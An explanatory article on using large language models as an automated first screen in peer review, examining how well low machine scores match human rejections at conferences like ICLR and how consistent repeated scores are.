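# Reliability and manipulation resistance of automated first-pass peer review

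## What an automated first pass does and what counts as a clear rejection

In peer review, independent experts judge research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. A typical submission goes to three or four reviewers, who write comments and give a rating. A more senior researcher then reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Nearly all reviewers are volunteers, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work. The chairs of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, say that reviewers judge correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new and important). They call correctness mostly objective, though laborious to verify, and significance "entirely subjective".

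A desk rejection is when an editor or conference chair rejects a submission without full review. The *Papers Review Process* for CHI 2027, the main conference on human-computer interaction, lists the usual grounds: an unfinished paper, author names left in, the wrong template, text not in English, a topic clearly out of scope, or a paper too flawed to review.

In an automated first pass, a large language model (LLM) reads a submission before any human reviewer does. An LLM is an AI system trained on text, and it can write a review of a paper or give it a score. How far a venue can rely on the result depends on whether the LLM rejects the right papers, whether it gives the same paper the same verdict each time, and how easily authors can manipulate it.

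Venues are interested in an automated first pass because submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) counted nearly 29,000 main-track submissions to its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, one of the largest in the field. About 23,000 passed the policy compliance checks, nearly twice as many as the year before, and the committee tripled to more than 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) puts the initial count above 30,000, probably because that count was taken earlier. Submissions to ICLR rose 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while its pool of reviewers grew by 18% (ICLR, 2026). CHI received 6,730 submissions, up 34%, according to CHI 2026's *Papers Chairs’ Welcome*.

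Journals are also under strain. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and deputy editors reject many of them at the initial screening, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), a summary of a study by the journal's own editors. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal rejected a paper only because it lacked the capacity to review it. ICLR's response for 2027 is to limit each author to 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major conference in the field to one. Another response is an automated first pass. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 cost less than a dollar per paper.

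### From a PDF to a recommendation

AIPR, a commercial reviewing platform, is convenient to follow from end to end because its scoring formula is public, though its detailed instructions are not. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) describes the platform and tests it on papers from ICLR 2026. Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, but published the analysis plan before matching any scores to outcomes.

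An automated first pass starts with the PDF that authors submit. The format was made for the printed page, so equations and tables do not always convert to clean text. The organizers of the AAAI-26 pilot resampled every image to one resolution, converted each paper to marked-up text with a program called olmOCR, and gave the model both versions. Respondents to the pilot's survey still complained of misread equations and tables. AIPR uploads the PDF directly. Mistakes at this stage affect the rest of the review, since a model that misreads a results table then assesses the paper on the wrong results.

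The instructions come next, and they usually include a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns a high or low mark on each. AIPR's rubric runs to about 2,200 words, with another 1,200 specifying the form of the output. The system first reads the paper to produce scores, justifications and quoted passages. It then reads the paper again to check the quotes against the manuscript, and searches a bibliographic index for citations the authors missed. Georgantas also gave the same model a one-paragraph prompt of about fifty words asking how good the paper was. This prompt separated accepted from rejected papers nearly as well as the long instructions, which mainly made the scores steadier from run to run.

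AIPR then gives each paper five scores from 0 to 100, for novelty, rigor, applicability, clarity and citation. A technical fault disabled the citation score in the published test, and the other four had an average correlation of 0.49 with one another. This may be because the model partly fits the scores to an overall impression, or because good papers tend to be good in several ways at once.

The model does not choose the total. A fixed formula does:

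overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigor + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citation) ÷ 11.5

The divisor is the sum of the weights, so the result stays between 0 and 100. Georgantas set the weights on a separate collection of manuscripts and froze them before the ICLR test. Take an invented paper that applies a known method to a new dataset, competently and in good prose:

| Criterion | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
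|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Rigor | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Applicability | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Clarity | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Citation | 75 | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Total | | 11.5 | 717.5 |

Dividing 717.5 by 11.5 gives 62.4. A plain average of the same five scores would be 68, so the weighting lowers this paper's score by more than five points for being unoriginal. Ten more points for clarity would add 0.9 to the total, while ten more for novelty would add 3.5. Novelty and applicability together make up almost 70% of the score, and a model probably relies most on the authors' own account of why their work matters when it scores these two criteria.

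A venue has to choose a cutoff before it can use scores to reject papers. The invented paper passes with a cutoff of 60, but it would probably be flagged if the venue instead flagged the lowest-scoring fifth. When Georgantas ran AIPR with a smaller model on 300 papers, half of them rejected by ICLR, the lowest fifth scored between 44 and 63. With the larger model that AIPR uses in production, the lowest fifth reached up to 70. A venue that changed models would therefore have to set a new cutoff. Georgantas treats the 60-point cutoff only as a diagnostic, because the production scores are clustered so high that almost no papers fall below it.

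The last step is to recommend rejecting the paper, sending it to reviewers, or having a person look at it. If a venue skips the arithmetic and asks the model whether to accept, the model may accept too many papers. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational-linguistics conference, without telling the models what share to accept. Four of them accepted nearly all the manuscripts, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

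### Clear rejections and the two kinds of error

Researchers check a first pass against the verdicts of human reviewers, which are inconsistent. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has run experiments on how often its decisions would change under a second review. Georgantas summarizes the experiments as showing that roughly half of the accepted papers would change, although reviewers are fairly dependable at rejecting weak work. It would be unreasonable to expect an automated first pass to reproduce decisions that a second group of human reviewers would not.

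The useful target for an automated first pass is the clear rejection, a paper that independent human panels would reject with low ratings and little disagreement. If one paper gets scores of 3, 3 and 3 out of 10 and another gets 1, 2 and 6, both average 3, and a venue might well reject both. But one reviewer saw merit in the second paper, and a different panel might have included two such reviewers. The second paper is therefore closer to borderline, and a screen that passes it has not clearly made an error.

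Conferences already use a category like this. In the two-phase process that AAAI (2026) describes for its 2027 conference, a paper with sufficiently negative first reviews is rejected at once, without a chance for its authors to reply. CHI 2026's *Papers Review Process* set up an "assisted desk reject" for papers "so far from acceptable as to make external reviews unnecessary", on grounds such as grossly insufficient data for the claims. Such a rejection involved the paper's two associate chairs (the researchers who manage its review) and the subcommittee chairs above them, and needed final approval from the papers chairs. The amount of senior attention required for papers that supposedly need little helps explain the appeal of automating the first reading.

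A clear rejection differs from an ordinary desk rejection, which an excellent paper can receive for using the wrong template. Even if a program detects formatting violations perfectly, that isn't evidence that it can judge research.

A first pass makes a false rejection when it rejects a paper that human review would have accepted, and a false pass when it lets through a paper that human review would have rejected. Many papers speak of "false negatives" instead, but the meaning of that term depends on what a study sets out to detect, so false-negative rates from two studies can measure opposite errors. Georgantas sets out to detect weak papers, so a false negative there is a weak paper with a high score, which is a false pass. In a study that sets out to predict acceptance, a false negative is a good paper marked down, which is a false rejection.

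Error rates also need to be compared with the base rate, the share of all submissions that are rejected regardless of the screen's output. ICLR (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, so a program that chose ICLR papers to reject at random would pick one that was not going to be accepted almost three times out of four. That rate counts withdrawn papers as submissions. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, reviewers and chairs rejected 61%, so the accuracy of random rejection depends on which papers a study includes.

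### Four degrees of authority

How an error affects an author depends on how the venue uses the machine's output. The venue can give it to the authors as advice, show it beside the human reviews, use it to flag the paper for a person to check, or use it to reject the paper without anyone checking.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors advice. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes offering it for a week in September 2026 to people submitting to ICLR 2027. Each eligible author could send in one paper, and each paper could go through once. Only the authors saw the feedback, and the organizers kept it out of the review process. If the tool wrongly calls a proof broken, the authors lose a few hours checking it.

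In the AAAI-26 pilot, all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review, labeled as such, along with at least two human reviews. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using a code interpreter to test the mathematics and web search to find related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. It gave no score or recommendation, so it stopped well before the threshold in AIPR's sequence. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), humans make every decision.

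An AI review can influence a decision even if it has no vote. Senior committee members could read the AI reviews when deciding which AAAI-26 papers went on to the second phase. Of the committee members who answered the survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. These are self-reports from people who chose to respond, and people don't always notice what swayed them. For the 2027 conference, AAAI still keeps ratings out of the AI review, and now shows it to reviewers only after they have submitted their own. This protects the reviewers' independence, though area chairs will still see the AI review.

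Flags are common, and people often mistake them for something stronger. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, write that ICLR 2026 used LLMs for "pre-review paper screening". ICLR (2025) announced something narrower. The chairs ran software that detects machine-written text and passed suspicious papers to area chairs, the researchers who oversee groups of submissions. They promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a violation, such as invented references or undisclosed heavy use of an LLM. The announcement came in November 2025, after authors had received their reviews, so the screening was not really pre-review. It also did not score the quality of the research.

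ICLR also ran a program that looked up each paper's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance over titles that authors had translated into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, and then the program chairs did so again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before any rejection, and authors could appeal. The journal publisher Frontiers also runs more than 50 automated checks before peer review, and it tells reviewers in its guide *How AIRA supports peer review* that a flag does not mean the research is unsound.

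CHI 2027 came closer to a first pass on quality. Its chairs planned a tool that would assess each paper for originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, and suggest candidates for assisted desk rejection. An associate chair would then read the paper along with the tool's report, and two more senior people would have to confirm any rejection. The conference's process page still describes this tool as in use, but *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) marks it as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review", so the page seems to describe a plan that the chairs dropped. A separate tool flags papers for ordinary desk rejection, and humans check what it flags. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that a "human in the loop" is a safeguard only if it is clear who sees the output and what happens when they disagree with it.

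None of these venues lets a machine reject a paper for poor quality without a human checking the decision. The closest is an ICLR 2027 rule that if authors exceed their quota, the conference will desk-reject the excess papers at random, without assessing their content. NeurIPS reserved the right to desk-reject papers in its 2026 position-paper track if their authors broke a promise not to use AI, but that rule also doesn't concern the quality of the paper. For now, anyone who wants to know how automated quality rejections would behave without human checks has to estimate it as Georgantas does, by scoring papers that already have a recorded human decision.

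### What a false pass costs

A false pass usually leads to an unnecessary round of human review. AAAI-26 assigned each paper one senior committee member and three reviewers in its first phase. At a conference run that way, wrongly passing 1,000 clear rejections would use up 3,000 reviews, and most of the papers would still be rejected. That is wasteful when reviewers are scarce, but it leaves the venue no worse off than if it had no screen. An author who manipulates the first pass also gets a human review, but still has to convince the reviewers.

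The harm from a false rejection depends on how much authority the machine has. If it only flags papers, someone spends time reading a good paper and sends it on. If nobody checks its rejections, the authors lose their place at the conference, and the venue never learns of the mistake because it has no human review to compare with the machine's decision. This is a reason to set a low threshold for passing and accept many false passes, at least while human reviewers read the papers that pass.

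The argument weakens if reviewers can see the machine's score. People tend to go along with a machine's earlier judgment, a habit known as automation bias, so a reviewer who sees a score of 78 before opening the file may read the paper more favorably. A false pass could then influence the human decision too. CHI 2027 guards against this by stating on its process page that ratings from the screening stage do not determine the outcome of full review, and AAAI does so by leaving ratings out of its AI reviews.

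Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard suggested some journals could drop routine human reviews. An editor would instead read the paper, an AI review and the author's response to that review. Only the editor could then catch a paper that the AI had wrongly passed before it was published.

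## Do low machine scores match human rejections?

Researchers test an automated first pass by comparing its scores with human reviewers' decisions on the same papers. The test can only be as reliable as those decisions, and NeurIPS has measured how consistent they are. In both 2014 and 2021, it had two separate committees decide on a sample of that year's submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) report in *Review Arcade* that in 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

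Both figures come from the same disagreements. Suppose each committee accepts 23 of every 100 papers, and the other committee rejects half of those. Each committee then accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects. That is half of its own acceptances but only 15% of the other committee's 77 rejections, so rejections look more consistent partly because there are more of them. Even if both committees drew lots, a paper rejected by one would have only a 23% chance of being accepted by the other. The committees do better than that, at 15%, but this hardly proves that an ordinary rejected paper is bad.

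The disagreements probably fall mostly on middling papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence concluded from the 2014 experiment that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Hatzel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by the main computational-linguistics conferences. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.41 for rejected papers and 0.21 for accepted ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review, so the 0.41 figure is uncertain.

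Clear rejections are the easiest case to test, because a machine that gives a high score to a paper any committee would turn down is wrong. When a machine and a committee disagree about a middling paper, we can't tell which was wrong, since a second committee might have sided with the machine.

The experiments also suggest a rough ceiling on accuracy. In the example above, the committees disagree about 23 papers in 100, so a machine that predicted one committee's decisions as well as the other committee does would be right 77% of the time. If a machine scores much higher on a supposedly typical set of submissions, the test probably left out the hard ones.

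### The AIPR test

Georgantas ran the most direct test of whether a low score means rejection. The sample was 300 papers from ICLR 2026, of which the conference had rejected 150, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 50 as orals, the talks reserved for the highest-rated papers. AIPR read the originally submitted PDF of each paper, without the reviews. The model could not have memorized the decisions, because its training data ended in August 2025 and ICLR released them in January 2026. The main prediction, registered in advance, was that the lowest-scoring fifth would have a rejection rate well above the base rate and include almost no orals.

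The prediction held. The counts below follow from the percentages Georgantas gives for each fifth of the scores. The fifths differ in size because many papers have the same score.

| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected | Posters | Orals | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 59 | 53 | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 64–66 | 52 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 77% |
| 67–69 | 56 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 45% |
| 70–71 | 49 | 17 | 23 | 9 | 35% |
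| 72–81 | 84 | 15 | 41 | 28 | 18% |

ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest score band, compared with 50% of the whole sample. The band is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 95%. Across all 300 papers, the AUROC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen accepted paper had an 82% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The correlation between the machine scores and the average human reviewer rating was 0.52.

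AIPR is much better at finding weak papers than at ranking good ones. Among accepted papers, its scores had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings (0.11). Fifteen rejected papers scored 72 or more.

The number of false rejections depends heavily on the cutoff. If a venue rejected every paper scoring 63 or lower on the 100-point scale, it would lose six of the 150 accepted papers (4%). Raising the cutoff to 66 would triple that to eighteen (12%).

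Georgantas checked several other explanations for the result. The score's correlation with word count was only 0.20, so it is not just a measure of length. The result also did not depend on papers that might have been in the model's training data. The AUROC was 0.83 without the 70 papers that were online as preprints before the training cutoff. Weighting the score's components equally did not change the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.86 for papers on which the human reviewers mostly agreed and 0.79 for those on which they didn't, as one would expect if clear cases are easier.

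The sample favors AIPR in that a third of its accepted papers are orals, which should be the easiest to tell from rejections. Orals made up only about 6% of accepted papers at ICLR 2025, according to counts in *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025). A rough calculation from the table above gives an AUROC of 0.79 for rejected papers against posters alone and 0.84 against orals alone, so a realistic mix would lower the headline AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02.

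A more serious limit is that the 300-paper result comes from the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. The production model, GPT-5.4, scored only 100 of the papers. It did better, with an AUROC of 0.87, and ICLR had rejected every paper in its lowest band. But that band held only 15 papers, so the result is compatible with a true rejection rate of about 80%. Only 59% of the papers in the smaller model's lowest fifth were also in the larger model's lowest fifth. A venue that switched models could therefore reject a rather different set of authors, even if most papers in both sets deserved rejection.

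The test covers one year of one machine-learning conference, and the person who ran it owns the product. Georgantas released the scores and the analysis code but not the prompts, so others can recheck the statistics but can't rerun the scoring. Part of the agreement could also be between one language model and another, because some of the human verdicts may rest on machine-written reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that Pangram, a commercial detector, labeled 21% of all ICLR 2026 reviews as fully machine-written.

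Georgantas thinks the study supports using AIPR to send low-scoring papers to a person first, but does not recommend using it to reject papers.

### What the result would mean for 20,000 submissions

A low score is a more reliable sign of rejection at a real conference than in this sample, because half of the sample's papers were rejections and a real conference rejects a larger share. The lowest band contained 53 of the 150 rejected papers (35%) and 6 of the 150 accepted ones (4%). At ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4%, a conference with 1,000 submissions would reject 726, and about 257 of those would fall in the lowest band, along with about 11 of the 274 accepted papers. So about 96% of the papers in the band would be ones the conference would reject anyway. Georgantas puts the figure at 95.7%.

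Suppose a conference with 20,000 submissions rejects the lowest-scoring fifth without human review. At 95.7% precision, about 170 of those 4,000 papers would be false rejections, compared with nearly 1,100 if the papers were picked at random. ICLR papers get about four reviews each, so at that rate the conference would also save around 16,000 reviews, or more than 90 for each false rejection.

The estimate of 170 false rejections is imprecise: the confidence interval for the lowest band gives a range of about 70 to 360. In a natural mix of papers, which has more weak ones than the test sample did, the same cutoff would catch about 27% of submissions, not the 20% assumed in the example. The conference would then reject about 5,350 papers, about 220 of them wrongly. A lower cutoff that caught only 20% would presumably produce fewer false rejections, but six accepted papers are too few to estimate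 how many.

Another problem is that the base rate includes withdrawn papers, which AIPR never scored. Georgantas excluded 5,188 withdrawn papers and 908 desk-rejected ones because they had no reviews to compare with. The 95.7% precision therefore holds only if withdrawn papers would score about as badly as rejected ones. That seems plausible, since authors often withdraw when they expect rejection, but nobody has tested it. At the 61% base rate for papers that received a decision, the precision falls to about 93%, and the 4,000 rejections would include about 270 mistakes.

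Even so, these error rates compare well with those in the NeurIPS experiments. A paper that one human committee had rejected still had a 15% chance of being accepted by another, whereas a paper in AIPR's lowest band had about a 4% to 7% chance of acceptance, depending on the base rate. The comparison favors AIPR because it sets only the lowest-scoring quarter or so of papers against all the papers a human committee rejected. Human reviewers could presumably also pick out a worst quarter with a very low chance of acceptance, but they would have to read the papers first, which is the work the first pass would save.

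### Why other studies find weaker agreement

Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI scores as predictors of ICLR 2026 decisions, and the AI scores did clearly worse. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUROC of 0.82 and the average AI score had 0.71. (AIPR's 0.82 matches the human figure by coincidence. The samples are different, so this doesn't show that AIPR is as good as human reviewers.)

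The AI scores in this comparison came from official reviews that ICLR reviewers submitted and Pangram labeled as fully machine-written, not from a screening system. The models and prompts behind these reviews are unknown, and some reviewers may have changed the score before submitting it. A carefully designed screening pipeline would probably do better.

The human scores also had an advantage because there were more of them to average. Only about a fifth of the reviews were machine-written, so a typical paper had several human scores and perhaps one AI score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank to 0.80 for human scores against 0.75 for AI scores. Area chairs presumably also read both kinds of review before deciding, so both sets of scores would have influenced the decisions they were used to predict. Even 0.71 may therefore be too high an estimate for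 a machine whose scores area chairs don't see.

The results Hatzel and colleagues report for rejected papers look even worse. They had six models review the 984 ACL Rolling Review submissions, about a third of which had been rejected, using five different prompts. On the rejected papers, the highest correlation with human scores was 0.27, from GPT-5.4 with its best prompt. Its average over the five prompts was 0.19. The models also did no better than giving every rejected paper a 2.5 on the 1-to-5 scale. That would have missed the human score by 0.53 points on average, and the best model missed by 0.55.

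The baseline does well because the human scores for rejected papers lie close together, so a constant guess in the right place is never far off. That guess would be useless as a first pass because it gives every paper the same score. A first pass has to tell bad papers from good ones, and ranking the bad ones among themselves matters much less. AIPR also ranks rejected papers poorly. Within its 150 rejected papers, the correlation with reviewer ratings was 0.29, about what GPT-5.4 achieved with its best prompt. The two studies use slightly different measures of correlation, but their results roughly agree where they overlap.

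On accepted and rejected papers together, the best model in Review Arcade reached 0.39, compared with AIPR's 0.52. Much of that difference could come from the data. AIPR's scores were compared with the average of several reviewers' scores, while the rejected papers in Review Arcade had barely more than one review each, and a single reviewer's score is noisy. The models in Review Arcade also received only the captions of figures. The collection includes only reviews that people agreed to share, and its rejected papers are much shorter than the accepted ones, so they may not be typical.

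In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) conclude that LLMs score weak papers too highly, which would be a problem in a first pass. They had 12 models rate 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, and the results varied widely by model. On papers from ICLR 2025, Llama-3.3-70B scored on average 1.8 points above the human reviewers on a 10-point scale, while GPT-5.4 scored half a point below them. About a quarter of those ICLR papers had been rejected, but Llama gave fewer than 3% of the sample a score below 8, so it must have given 8 or more to roughly nine in ten of the rejected papers.

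A first pass can still work when a model scores generously. If the model adds two points to every paper, the lowest fifth stays the same and only a fixed cutoff goes wrong. Ties are more damaging, because the lowest fifth can't be identified when too many papers get the same score. This happened with Llama, which was allowed only six possible scores. AIPR's scores also bunch together, but on a 100-point scale, and the table above shows that their order is still informative.

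Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers. The correlation between the models' scores and human scores was 0.15, about the same as the 0.14 between pairs of human reviewers on the same papers. When human reviewers agree this little, we can't judge a machine well by its correlation with individual reviewers. The models' scores were higher, though, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 against a human average of 4.3.

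The most favorable result comes from Sahu and colleagues. Their system, ReviewerToo, uses a panel of simulated reviewers with different temperaments and a simulated area chair that weighs their reviews. It matched ICLR's decision on 81.8% of 1,963 papers from 2025, while the average human reviewer matched it on 83.9%. The better simulated reviewers, taken individually, matched it on about 70%. Rejecting every paper would have matched it on 54.5%.

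Both headline figures are above the rough ceiling of 77% that the NeurIPS experiments suggest, and the sample explains a good part of this. Two thirds of its accepted papers are orals or spotlights, the two highest tiers, which made up only 16% of acceptances at the actual conference. The sample therefore contains few borderline acceptances, the papers on which committees disagree most. The human reviewers also had an advantage because their own scores fed into the decisions they were "predicting". A conference should therefore not expect 81.8% accuracy on its ordinary submissions.

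Accuracy also doesn't show how errors divide between false passes and false rejections, which matters more for a first pass than the total. The ReviewerToo paper labels two columns as error rates, but they fit its accuracy figures only if they are the shares of papers judged correctly. Read that way, the simulated reviewer that focused most on experiments rejected 87% of the papers that ICLR rejected, but also 55% of the papers that ICLR accepted, so no conference could use it.

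AIPR would produce almost the same result with a different cutoff. Rejecting every paper that scored 71 or lower would catch 90% of the rejected papers in its sample but also throw out 54% of the accepted ones. This suggests that the studies conflict less than their headline results imply. Current models' scores predict human reviewers' decisions moderately well. They are not accurate enough to sort all submissions into accept and reject, but they may be accurate enough to identify a lowest-scoring group that contains few good papers. Only the AIPR test examined such a group directly, so the evidence for trusting low scores comes mostly from 59 papers.

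Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found that a machine reviewer can make many mistakes even on an easy test with no borderline papers. They gave a reviewing system built on DeepSeek-R1 fifty rejected papers with human scores from 1 to 4 and fifty accepted papers with scores from 6 to 9. With a fixed pass mark of 6, the system got 73.7% right.

### Which papers a first pass misjudges

When AIPR gave a rejected paper a low score, its reason was often the same as the human reviewers'. One such paper tested its method on a three-year personal diary stitched together from unrelated video clips. AIPR objected that the authors had not measured how much their gains depended on this construction, and a human reviewer asked how clips from 931 different people could become one person's diary. Georgantas chose these examples by hand, so they show that such matches happen but not how often.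 In a rough estimate by Hatzel and colleagues, GPT-5.4's reviews contained about 54% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised in rejected papers. Another language model matched the weaknesses, and the study did not check its matches against human judgments.

False passes tend to be competent papers with little to contribute. AIPR gave a rejected paper on designing circuits with neural networks 77 points, well into its top band. The paper was well written and well executed, but a reviewer called its contribution "an arguably trivial combination" of existing methods. A reader needs to know the field and have a view about what counts as a step forward to see that. Sahu and colleagues likewise find that their simulated reviewers check facts and cover the literature well, but judge new methods and theoretical contributions poorly.

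AIPR's component scores are consistent with this. The novelty score was the worst at separating accepted from rejected papers, with an AUROC of 0.72, and the rigor score was the best, with 0.78. But the total score gives novelty twice the weight of rigor, so a paper that looks original to the model gets a large bonus on the criterion it judges worst. The difference between the two AUROCs is within the margin of error, and Georgantas found that reweighting the components hardly changes the overall result.

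Other false passes have flaws that don't show in the text. AIPR cannot rerun an experiment or work through a proof again, so a paper with wrong results and a tidy write-up will look fine. *LLM-REVal* demonstrates this, although that was not its purpose. Li, Gu and colleagues had a language model write complete papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. The model predicted the results because running the experiments would have taken too long. The reviewing system accepted 78% of these papers and 49% of the real ones.

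Human annotators disagreed with the machine's assessments more often than they agreed. The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had beaten the human one by the most, and asked annotators which paper was better. The annotators chose the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33% of the time. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the 78% figure does not depend on it. A first pass of this kind would have sent dozens of papers with made-up results to human reviewers, who would have had to detect the fabrication themselves.

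Errors that leave a trace in the text are a more promising target. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge reviewing systems by the errors they find as well as by how closely they imitate human scores. They planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 published papers, one at a time, and had several systems review the results. The systems caught a contradiction more often the closer it lay to the paper's main claims, which is desirable in a first pass. The test may be somewhat easy, since human raters thought that about a third of a sample of the planted passages did not fit the surrounding sentences. The test also did not measure whether the systems can detect invented results that are consistent with one another.

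Less is known about false rejections, although they do more harm if nobody checks the machine's decisions. Georgantas describes two orals that AIPR underrated, marking both down for claiming more than their theory supported. Human reviewers raised the same complaint but forgave it because they liked the contribution. A good paper could plausibly lose points this way, but these two scored 74 and 75 and would have cleared a cutoff at the lowest fifth. A venue would want to know about the six accepted papers that did land in the smaller model's lowest band, but Georgantas does not discuss them individually.

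A simulation by Li, Gu and colleagues hints at what such papers might be like. A language model revised the papers that had failed, following the machine's reviews, and resubmitted them for up to five more rounds. Most scores rose, and every machine-written paper had passed after two revisions, but a few human papers never passed. Real ICLR reviewers had given these papers scores of around 5 out of 10, and ICLR 2024 had accepted one. The human papers that got low machine scores tended to be about bias, risk, attacks or the limitations of existing systems, and human papers with more negative words in their abstracts got lower machine scores. The team concludes that LLM reviewers have an aversion to critical work. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a handful of papers with middling human scores, though they report the same patterns with three other families of models.

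AIPR's results by research area fit this suspicion. In the 300-paper sample, papers on generative models received an average AIPR score of 70.0, and ICLR had accepted 44% of them. Papers on alignment, fairness, safety and privacy averaged only 66.2, although ICLR had accepted 62% of them. Papers on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, had the lowest average, 63.1, although ICLR had accepted half of them. Li, Xiong and colleagues also find that LLMs inflate scores less, or less consistently, for AI safety and fairness than for fields such as machine-learning systems. The AIPR groups have only 12 to 25 papers each, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

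If the pattern is real, a single cutoff for a whole conference would treat some fields unfairly even when the machine ranks papers well within each field. In interpretability, the most extreme case, all six accepted papers in the AIPR sample scored above all six rejected ones, but the group's average score was at the edge of the lowest band. A venue could avoid this problem by comparing papers only with others in the same area. However, it would then have to set each area's cutoff from far fewer papers, and small areas might have too few past decisions to do this reliably.

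## Does the same paper get the same verdict twice?

The AIPR results in the previous section are based on one score per paper. If a second run would have scored the papers differently, some were in the lowest band by chance.

### Why an unchanged paper gets a different score

An LLM writes a review roughly one word at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one at random, favoring the likelier ones. A different draw early in a review can change everything after it. If the first weakness listed is a missing comparison rather than an unclear figure, later text builds on that point. The score usually comes last, so it depends on all the text before it.

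A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At 0, it always picks the likeliest one. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and produced three reviews of each paper without fixing the random seed, the number that makes the model's random choices repeatable. The scripts also picked at random among several phrasings of the instructions, so the instructions could differ between runs too.

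Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results, because small rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change a close choice. Systems that write no text can also vary. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible rating. Two readings of the same paper gave different top ratings 5% of the time.

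The other causes of differing verdicts are the wording of the instructions, the choice of model, and updates to the model. Random variation between runs raises some papers' scores and lowers others, so its effects roughly cancel over a whole conference, but a new prompt or model can shift nearly every score in the same direction.

### Identical runs

Georgantas ran AIPR's production model twice on each of ten papers and calculated the standard deviation of each paper's scores. The median was 0.7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the one-paragraph prompt on the same model and papers. With two runs, the standard deviation is the difference between the scores divided by √2, so a typical paper's score moved by about one point under AIPR and about four under the one-paragraph prompt.

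Ten papers is a small sample, although the gap between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Two runs also often give similar scores by chance, so the median of deviations estimated from two runs is too low. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true deviations are about 50% larger, or roughly 1.0 and 4.2. *Style over Substance?* (2026) uses a stronger design, with ten reviews of each of ten papers for every model.

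Hatzel and colleagues have far more data, though on weaker models. They ran four open-weight models, which anyone can download, three times on each of their 984 papers with each of five prompts. On average, the three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and for 22.1% the gap was more than half a point on the 1-to-5 scale. Scores differed only slightly less often for rejected papers (37.7%) than for accepted ones (41.9%).

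None of this shows up in averages over all the papers. The models' average error against human scores varied by only about 0.02 points from run to run, because papers whose scores rose offset those whose scores fell. A program chair who ran such a screen twice would probably see almost the same number of rejections both times and might conclude that it was reliable, even though the two lists of rejected papers differed.

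The share of papers with inconsistent scores ranged from 8.8% for Llama-3.3-70B with one prompt to 84.7% for Qwen3.6-35B with another. Part of that range comes from the scale, because a coarse scale hides small changes and enlarges the rest. The prompt that produced the 84.7% figure allowed fractional scores, and only 33.7% of papers had scores that differed by more than half a point. With a different prompt that required whole numbers, Qwen's scores differed for 60.8% of papers, always by at least a full point.

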